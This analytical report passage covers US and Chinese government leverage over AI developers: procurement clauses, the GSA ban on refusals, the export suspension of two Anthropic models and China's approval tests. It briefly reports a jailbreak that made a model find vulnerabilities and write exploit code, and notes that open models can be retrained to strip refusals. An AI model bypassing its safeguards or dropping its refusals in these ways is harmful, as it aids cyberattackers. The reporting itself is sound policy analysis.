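Under the clause, only the buyer may rule out a lawful use. The buyer also writes some of the rules that apply. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it. The same memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to respect civil liberties and the privacy of Americans, but a supplier that has accepted the clause can't refuse a use because it interprets those duties more strictly than the Pentagon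 does.

The June memorandum also directs security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. Officials would not have to call such a company a security risk to end its contracts.

By May 2026 eight companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (Department of War) lists them as SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond when asked about the financial terms.

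It is unclear how much more these companies conceded than Anthropic had. A person quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) says one agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. OpenAI says its red lines are domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* doubt that such limits mean much unless the contract contains explicit exceptions. The doubt is justified for constitutional rights, because unconstitutional surveillance is already not a lawful use. A human oversight requirement could add protection only if it is stricter than the Pentagon's own directive.

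A contractual right to every lawful use of a model is also of limited value if the model refuses requests. The Pentagon evidently saw this problem. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after The Intercept sued for it, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. If OpenAI's account is correct, a supplier could still get a term removed in early 2026 and keep its contract.

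That may be harder now. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC in May that relying on one company would have been irresponsible and that the Pentagon had made sure it had several. With eight suppliers on the same networks, the Pentagon can replace any of them more easily, even though none depends on the Pentagon for much of its income.

### Civilian agencies

Outside the military, the federal government has paid almost nothing for some of its AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge agencies $1 for a year's use of their chatbots. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

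At those prices, a company loses no income if the government cancels, but it does lose access to a huge workforce that might have got used to its product and a public endorsement that might have impressed other customers. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reports that GSA ended Anthropic's deal during the dispute with the Pentagon. Low prices can also help the seller, because an agency that has rebuilt its routines around one chatbot will find it harder to leave when the price goes up.

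GSA then tried to extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian contracts. On 6 March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, it published a draft clause, citing the White House budget office's April 2025 instructions to agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. Companies on GSA's main list of approved suppliers would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

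The draft would have covered any contractor that used AI in its work for the government, not only AI developers, and banned components from foreign suppliers. Contractors objected strongly, and GSA rewrote the clause twice. The June version dropped the sweeping licence, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains, and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models. It kept the ban on refusals, according to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation*. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased introduction.

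GSA issued the clause on 28 September, with effect from 19 October. It now applies only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature". Earlier drafts had required models to be free of ideological bias, but the final text asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. On other points the government kept or increased its power:

- The clause still overrides any conflicting commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* points out.
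- The government can suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed a problem with performance, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.
- Officials may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose.
- A supplier has seven days to tell the government about a change that makes a model substantially more biased, less safe or less accurate.

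Contractors as a group therefore won more from GSA than Anthropic had won alone from the Pentagon. They had a formal chance to comment, and GSA could hardly do without all of them. But the override still matters for a developer with strict usage rules, because the contract prevails if it allows something the developer's policy forbids. The override can't by itself make a model answer a request, however.

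### What police contracts did for Chinese AI firms

The best-known evidence that Chinese purchasing changes what companies make comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by facial-recognition companies, and matched the winners with the software they had registered. Some police forces could offer far more surveillance video than others, and the economists used each force's camera network to estimate how much it had. They then compared the change in companies' software output after winning contracts with data-rich forces to the change after winning contracts with data-poor ones.

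Companies that won data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than companies that won data-poor ones. Both groups had gained a police customer and public money, so the difference suggests that the data itself helped. Video from a police contract can train an algorithm that also unlocks doors or identifies shoppers. A companion paper, *AI-tocracy* (2023), written with Andrew Kao, found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest. The state's interest in controlling protest thus created demand for facial recognition, and officials did not have to order companies to build it.

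Yitu's contract with the Shanghai railway police does not fit the data explanation well, because the company had to delete the data, though its engineers could have kept what they had learned. Another possible explanation is that police forces with many cameras are more demanding customers.

This kind of influence probably matters less for developers of language models, who train mainly on text and code and have little use for a police force's video archive.

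### DeepSeek in government offices

Chinese officials adopted DeepSeek's models quickly after the release of R1. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek to help with tasks such as document processing. Many other local governments announced similar projects that spring.

Buying these systems gave the state little power over DeepSeek. Because the company gives its models away, a district can run one on its own servers without paying DeepSeek or negotiating with it, whereas an American agency that wants to use Claude has to agree on terms with Anthropic. Most of the money goes to the companies that supply the hardware and set up the system. Since DeepSeek makes no sales from these projects, the state can't put pressure on it by threatening to stop buying.

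Computing power gives Beijing a better opportunity for control. According to The Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) provides for government procurement of computing services, leasing of computing power, and a national system to monitor and distribute it. The agency that owns the largest state companies is also pressing them to invest more in computing. If these plans succeed, the state could buy capacity in bulk and decide which developers get it and on what conditions. A start-up short of chips would find those conditions hard to refuse. However, the planned purchases may not happen, and the largest developers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, run their own data centres.

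The two governments use purchasing for different ends. Washington's contracts mostly secure permission to use the best American models, because the companies that own them can withhold them. Beijing has less need for permission to use models whose weights are public, and its purchases do more to determine which products sell and who gets computing power. Neither government accounts for enough of a leading developer's known sales to dictate to it as a customer. Purchasing gives governments more control over smaller, specialised suppliers, as it did with China's facial-recognition companies.

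### Are Chinese developers less involved in military work?

The Cairo Review claims that OpenAI and Anthropic are deeply involved in the American military-industrial complex, but that there is no evidence of Chinese AI laboratories being similarly involved in China's. The American firms' involvement is well documented, including in more than 400 pages of contract papers described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", intelligence and logistics, for up to $200 million each. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, according to The Cairo Review.

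In China, private companies sell AI to the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The leading suppliers were state-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were newer, non-traditional suppliers, and most of these were young companies. Because the study counts AI of every kind, it does not show whether the military buys from the developers of China's best models.

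The evidence on those developers is thinner and more disputed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, on its export blacklist for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. That June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. In October Reuters reported finding a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle by the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's models.

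The claim of "no evidence" is therefore too strong, but most of these findings show the army using DeepSeek's models, which doesn't require the company's help. An arms maker can download the weights and retrain the model to remove its refusals without the company's knowledge. The American official's claim that DeepSeek helps willingly would be much more serious if true, but he published no proof. The difference in secrecy also makes the comparison uneven, since The Intercept could sue the Pentagon for its contracts and nobody can do that to the Chinese army.

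On the public record, American frontier developers do more direct work for their military than Chinese developers do for theirs. This is weak evidence of which military has better access to AI, because China's can use an open model without a contract. The Pentagon seems to want a similar option. Michael has called American open models a priority, and two of the eight companies admitted to the classified networks, Nvidia and Reflection, make them.

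## Who decides whether an AI model is released

A government that buys AI can set terms only for its own use of a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further, imposing an order that made two of Anthropic's models unavailable to everyone and then asking OpenAI to hold back a new model. It had no established procedure for either action. Since 2023, China has required companies to complete an established procedure before offering a chatbot to the public.

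### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS News, he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating companies could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom they would choose with officials.

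Under the order, developers kept the final say over release, at least on paper. The order sets no timetable for the public launch, though some summaries describe a 30-day review before public release. It also cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence for new models, and it gives nobody a right to sue over how officials apply it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial government machinery behind it.

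### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model.

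Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

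The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking was even harder for business customers, many of whom had connected Claude to their own software, which sends requests automatically and may serve staff in several countries. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

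The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court, yet it obeyed this order within hours, probably because defying an export order could have led to prosecution.

### What the government had seen

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

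White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Members of Congress later asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

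The best argument for acting so quickly is that officials can lift a restriction later but cannot take back what a foreign user has already obtained. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) presents the government's case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

Anthropic disputed those merits the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that treating every such finding as grounds for a recall would stop all new releases by all developers. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's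 own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, foreigners could still get from a Chinese developer everything that the order denied them.

Anthropic had an obvious stake in these results, but the government has published no evidence against them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, judged both its original and improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

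It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. The company did not mention the request that Sacks described in either of its two statements. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when his department first raised its concerns and whether it gave the company the facts and time to respond. Sacks and Anthropic may be describing the same exchange, in which the company declined to withdraw a model over a flaw it considered minor. Officials would have had reason to check that judgement themselves, since Anthropic stood to lose money if it was wrong. But the precautionary argument justifies a short suspension for testing better than one of 18 days.

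### The legal basis

The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners without identifying any such use. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

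The essay's main objection is that giving someone access to Fable 5 is not an "export". A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, such as source code, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release.

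The government's likely reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation. The essay answers that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This analogy works well for an ordinary user but is weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model, and a narrower order could have targeted that conduct directly.

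### What changed before the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to News Times (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

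By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes these commitments as given in exchange for lifting the controls.

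If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, the new classifier made little difference to national security, and the government's main gain was the promise of closer cooperation. But some of that cooperation was not new, since Anthropic had been working with federal testers for nearly two years and had let them examine Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

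*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 June, confirms that the government asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it had shown officials the models and its plans, and that "at their request" it would start with a small group of trusted partners. It complied, but argued in the same post that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

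The request to limit GPT-5.6 came from the White House's science and technology policy office and its national cyber director's office. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies took part in the preview. OpenAI said in its public post only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The memo suggests much closer government control than the post does. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

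The Commerce Department cleared a wider release after further tests, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The actual delay may have been shorter or longer than 13 days, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier full-launch date. The review may also have affected the product. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

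OpenAI described cooperation as the quickest route to a full release. The government had not ordered it to cooperate, but had just shut down its main rival's best models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. The order had classified the cyber test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Large companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, according to Fortune (2026). The framework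 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to perform badly on them. That does not explain why they would withhold the procedure and its deadlines. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours big companies, because they have read the rules and most developers of open-source models have not.

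States as well as the federal executive set rules for frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to seek permission before a release. New York and Illinois have also passed safeguards. Members of Congress have proposed overriding some state AI laws, but many Democrats oppose this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

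### How China approves a public AI service

China's system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every general-purpose chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

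The company first assesses its own training data and model, or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office with supporting material such as its user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials examine the documents and try out the service, then pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

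A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The other groups include discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political. A national standard with broadly similar tests replaced this one in November 2025.

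These tests mainly check what a chatbot says. They do not measure how well a model can break into computer systems, which is the danger that worried the US government. A Chinese model with hacking skills like those of Mythos 5 could pass if it handled political questions correctly, although other agencies might still intervene.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision, and lawyers commonly advise companies to allow several months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total had passed 600 by late 2025. The regulator does not publish how many applications are refused or withdrawn, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

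This system regulates services, so it does not clearly cover the release of open-weight models. A company that posts a model's weights on a foreign website is not obviously offering a service to the Chinese public, and the Interim Measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use. DeepSeek needs a filing to offer its chatbot in China, but a programmer in Brazil can download its weights without one. The 2024 standard required companies offering a service in China on another developer's model to use one that the regulator had already accepted. Beijing can therefore control which open models Chinese consumers encounter, but not how people elsewhere use them.

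American export rules have a similar gap. They generally exempt software that a company has already made widely available, so the Commerce Department would find it difficult to withdraw an open-weight model as it withdrew Fable 5. Even with clear authority, it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

### Speed, predictability and appeal

The American government stopped Fable 5 in a single evening. China can also act fast, as it did when it removed Didi's apps from stores, but it seldom needs to block an unapproved chatbot because companies wait for permission to launch. That delay comes before anyone relies on the product. Washington intervened after release, which harmed Anthropic and its existing customers, including organisations in allied countries that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their networks.

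Even the improvised American reviews were quicker than a typical Chinese filing for a new service. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. The United States compares less favourably when a company already has an approved service. DeepSeek put its R1 model into its chatbot on the day it published the weights, which suggests an established developer does not have to wait months for each new version.

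Chinese developers also have a clearer idea of what they must do. They can read the standard, run the tests themselves and hire consultants who have been through the process. They still cannot know how strictly a provincial office will apply the rules or how long it will take, and a successful filing does not protect them from other sudden interventions, like the one that undid the sale of Manus. In June 2026, an American developer did not know which test its model had to pass, who would decide or what would persuade officials to reverse the decision. The August framework may have answered these questions for the companies that have read it, but its voluntary status is doubtful. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably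 use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

The United States allows more open disagreement than China does. Anthropic published its objections within hours, OpenAI criticised the process while complying with it, and both Democrats and Republicans questioned the Commerce Department. Chinese companies can in principle ask for a review of an official decision or challenge it in court, but no AI developer is publicly known to have done so over a filing.

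A formal appeal would have been difficult for Anthropic too. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts normally review federal agencies, so a company can mainly argue that a decision is unconstitutional or that officials exceeded their powers. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued over the order on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later. Anthropic needed more than five months to get a final ruling against the Pentagon in California. It got Fable 5 restored in less than three weeks by negotiating, so a lawsuit would have been of little use even if Anthropic had been certain to win.

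Anthropic has since proposed a law that would require a judge's approval for such orders. Under its draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have fallen far short of that threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. Anthropic's bill would give developers a real hearing, but officials who feared an imminent cyberattack would have to leave the model online until they had convinced a judge.

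## Informal pressure on American technology firms and its legal limits

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. American officials often get technology companies to comply without issuing an order. In November 2026 President Trump and Vice President JD Vance used informal pressure to bring back the chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. American courts restrain such pressure mainly when officials use it to suppress speech, so a company has little legal protection when the government tries to influence who runs it.

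### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang had led Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, after he disclosed personal conduct that broke company rules and amid reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him. On 17 November Huang said publicly that he would be honoured to return. A few hours later the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*. Jones promised a thorough search for a successor inside and outside the company.

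Trump had already begun to argue for Huang in public. Mollman (2026) gives the sequence in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On 16 November Trump said he "would not mind" a reinstatement. Four days later he said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", and on Sunday 22 November he urged the board to reinstate him. The board voted to do so that day and announced the decision the next morning.

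The private effort took place over the same weekend. *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*, by Haberman, Swan and Barnes, reports that Trump asked Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Vance tried to get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Huang later told the Senate Banking Committee that Vance had offered the board access to officials who could give the security assurance. IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* points out that this testimony does not establish whether Vance spoke to the directors himself. Representative Ro Khanna, who attended Huang's closed interview with House committees, says Vance did, according to Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*.

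Trump's own part is less clear. He said he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" (The New Republic's *Trump Sent Vance to Save Jensen Huang's Butt*). Semafor cited one person who said Trump had dialled into a board meeting. Trump would not confirm this and said only that he was "represented at the board" (The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*). He also said he and Huang had discussed the reinstatement on 22 November. But Huang testified that Trump had called him twice to ask about his family, and that he did not think the president expected anything in return (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*).

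### The board's reasons

NVIDIA announced that its directors had voted unanimously after several meetings with Huang had convinced them of his "candor and ability to lead". They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors would finish investigating the reported intelligence effort. Another new committee would oversee export controls, and the company would look for its first chief compliance officer.

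The directors did not explain what had changed in the five days since Jones had ruled out a return, but the financial markets may have been part of the reason. Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 11% between the resignation and Jones's statement, and the following days were among the worst for American stocks since 2008. Staff, investors and Elon Musk had backed a petition for Huang's return. When the board announced his return, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% in a day, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The directors therefore had strong commercial reasons to change their minds, and Haberman and colleagues say it is unclear how much pressure Trump needed to apply. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", but he was taking credit for a stock-market rally, so his statement is not the best evidence of what caused the decision.

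The assurances had legal value for the directors. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security*, says the directors could have been personally liable for failing to oversee the company if they had not pushed Huang to resign. She thinks his return became inevitable once the board was no longer legally vulnerable. She probably overstates the protection the White House could offer. It cannot stop shareholders from suing, and a statement that the government "does not possess evidence" of unlawful conduct is not a promise never to prosecute. The Justice Department was still criminally investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. But if shareholders did sue, the directors could show that they had asked the government about the risk before they acted.

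Nobody has produced evidence that Trump or Vance threatened Nvidia. According to Trump, the board asked for the assurance on national security, which suggests that at least some directors were already willing to reconsider. On the public record this looks more like a favour than a threat, but only the government could grant it, and a board that wanted a chief executive the president disliked could not count on the same help. Trump got the head of Nvidia reinstated a week after first raising the idea in public, without spending money or issuing an order, whereas the Obama administration had needed bailout money to remove the head of General Motors in 2009.

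The White House had motives besides friendship. Trump said the fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking. He and Vance also saw Huang, who supports open models, as a counterweight to companies that keep theirs closed, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Dnews' *WSJ*. The main drawback of the government's success was a loss of credibility, because it gave its assurance while its own investigators were still working. Five Democratic senators have asked which officials gave the assurance and exactly what they said.

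### How courts tell persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to criticise a company and ask it to change its conduct, but not to threaten one private party in order to silence another. The Supreme Court established this limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, thanking him in advance for his cooperation and reminding him that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not ban books or charge anyone with a crime, but police officers visited the distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued and won, because the Court thought people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats".

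In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's of London if it stopped doing business with the group. The justices held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. The appeals court below them had used four factors to decide such cases, and the justices worked through the same ones:

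- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has power over the company
- whether the company understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences

No single factor decides a case. The official's power matters a great deal, but *Bantam Books* shows that an official without direct power can still coerce someone. The plaintiffs lost in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), which arose after Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive to complain that the company's algorithms were promoting a book with false claims about Covid-19. The book's authors and publisher sued her, but a federal appeals court concluded that she had probably only tried to persuade Amazon, because a single senator could not punish the company and her letter threatened no specific consequence.

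Vullo's offer to Lloyd's also shows that not every favour is harmless. An official who offers to overlook a violation implies that the government will pursue it if the company refuses. If Vance had said that an investigation of Nvidia would end once Huang returned, his offer would have been very similar. The known assurances differed because they described what the government believed about Huang and did not depend on the board's vote.

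A plaintiff who wins the argument may still gain little. In July 2025 the appeals court ruled that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo because she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

### Proving who caused the harm

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made these suits much harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, so it dismissed the case without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision to restrict their own posts. Because they wanted a court order against future pressure,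 they also had to show that this was likely to happen again.

The platforms had begun to remove such posts under their own policies before much of the alleged pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show who was responsible for the removals. The dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff had shown enough, and warned that officials could now avoid the courts by applying pressure subtly. Their worry is fair because the best evidence of informal pressure is usually in private emails and calls, which a plaintiff can seldom obtain without first having a case.

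Officials sometimes publicly claim credit for a removal, which helps plaintiffs show that the government caused it. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a group used to report sightings of immigration agents in Chicago "following outreach" from her department. That month Apple removed several apps with a similar purpose from its App Store. The woman who ran the Facebook group and the developer of one of the apps, Eyes Up, sued in *Rosado v. Bondi*. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso, in Chicago, found that they were likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction. Unlike the users in *Murthy*, the plaintiffs could point to specific removals that followed specific demands.

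The injunction restrains only the government, so Apple and Facebook remained free to keep the app and the group off their services. A company that fears the administration might do so without a further demand.

### Decisions that are not speech

In each of these cases, the plaintiff was someone whose speech was restricted, not the company that gave in to officials. The book distributor did not sue Rhode Island, Lloyd's did not sue Vullo, and neither Apple nor Facebook sued Bondi. When the law does restrain officials, it is because the speaker has different interests from the company and brings a claim. When officials press a company to change its chief executive or its prices, usually no one outside the company has a claim to bring.

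Presidents have long pressured companies over prices. In April 1962, US Steel and several competitors announced an increase that President Kennedy had hoped to prevent. He denounced them on television, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon began to shift orders to companies that had not raised their prices. The steelmakers withdrew the increase within three days. The Court did not decide Bantam Books until the following year, and it would have helped them little anyway, because a price is a business decision rather than speech.

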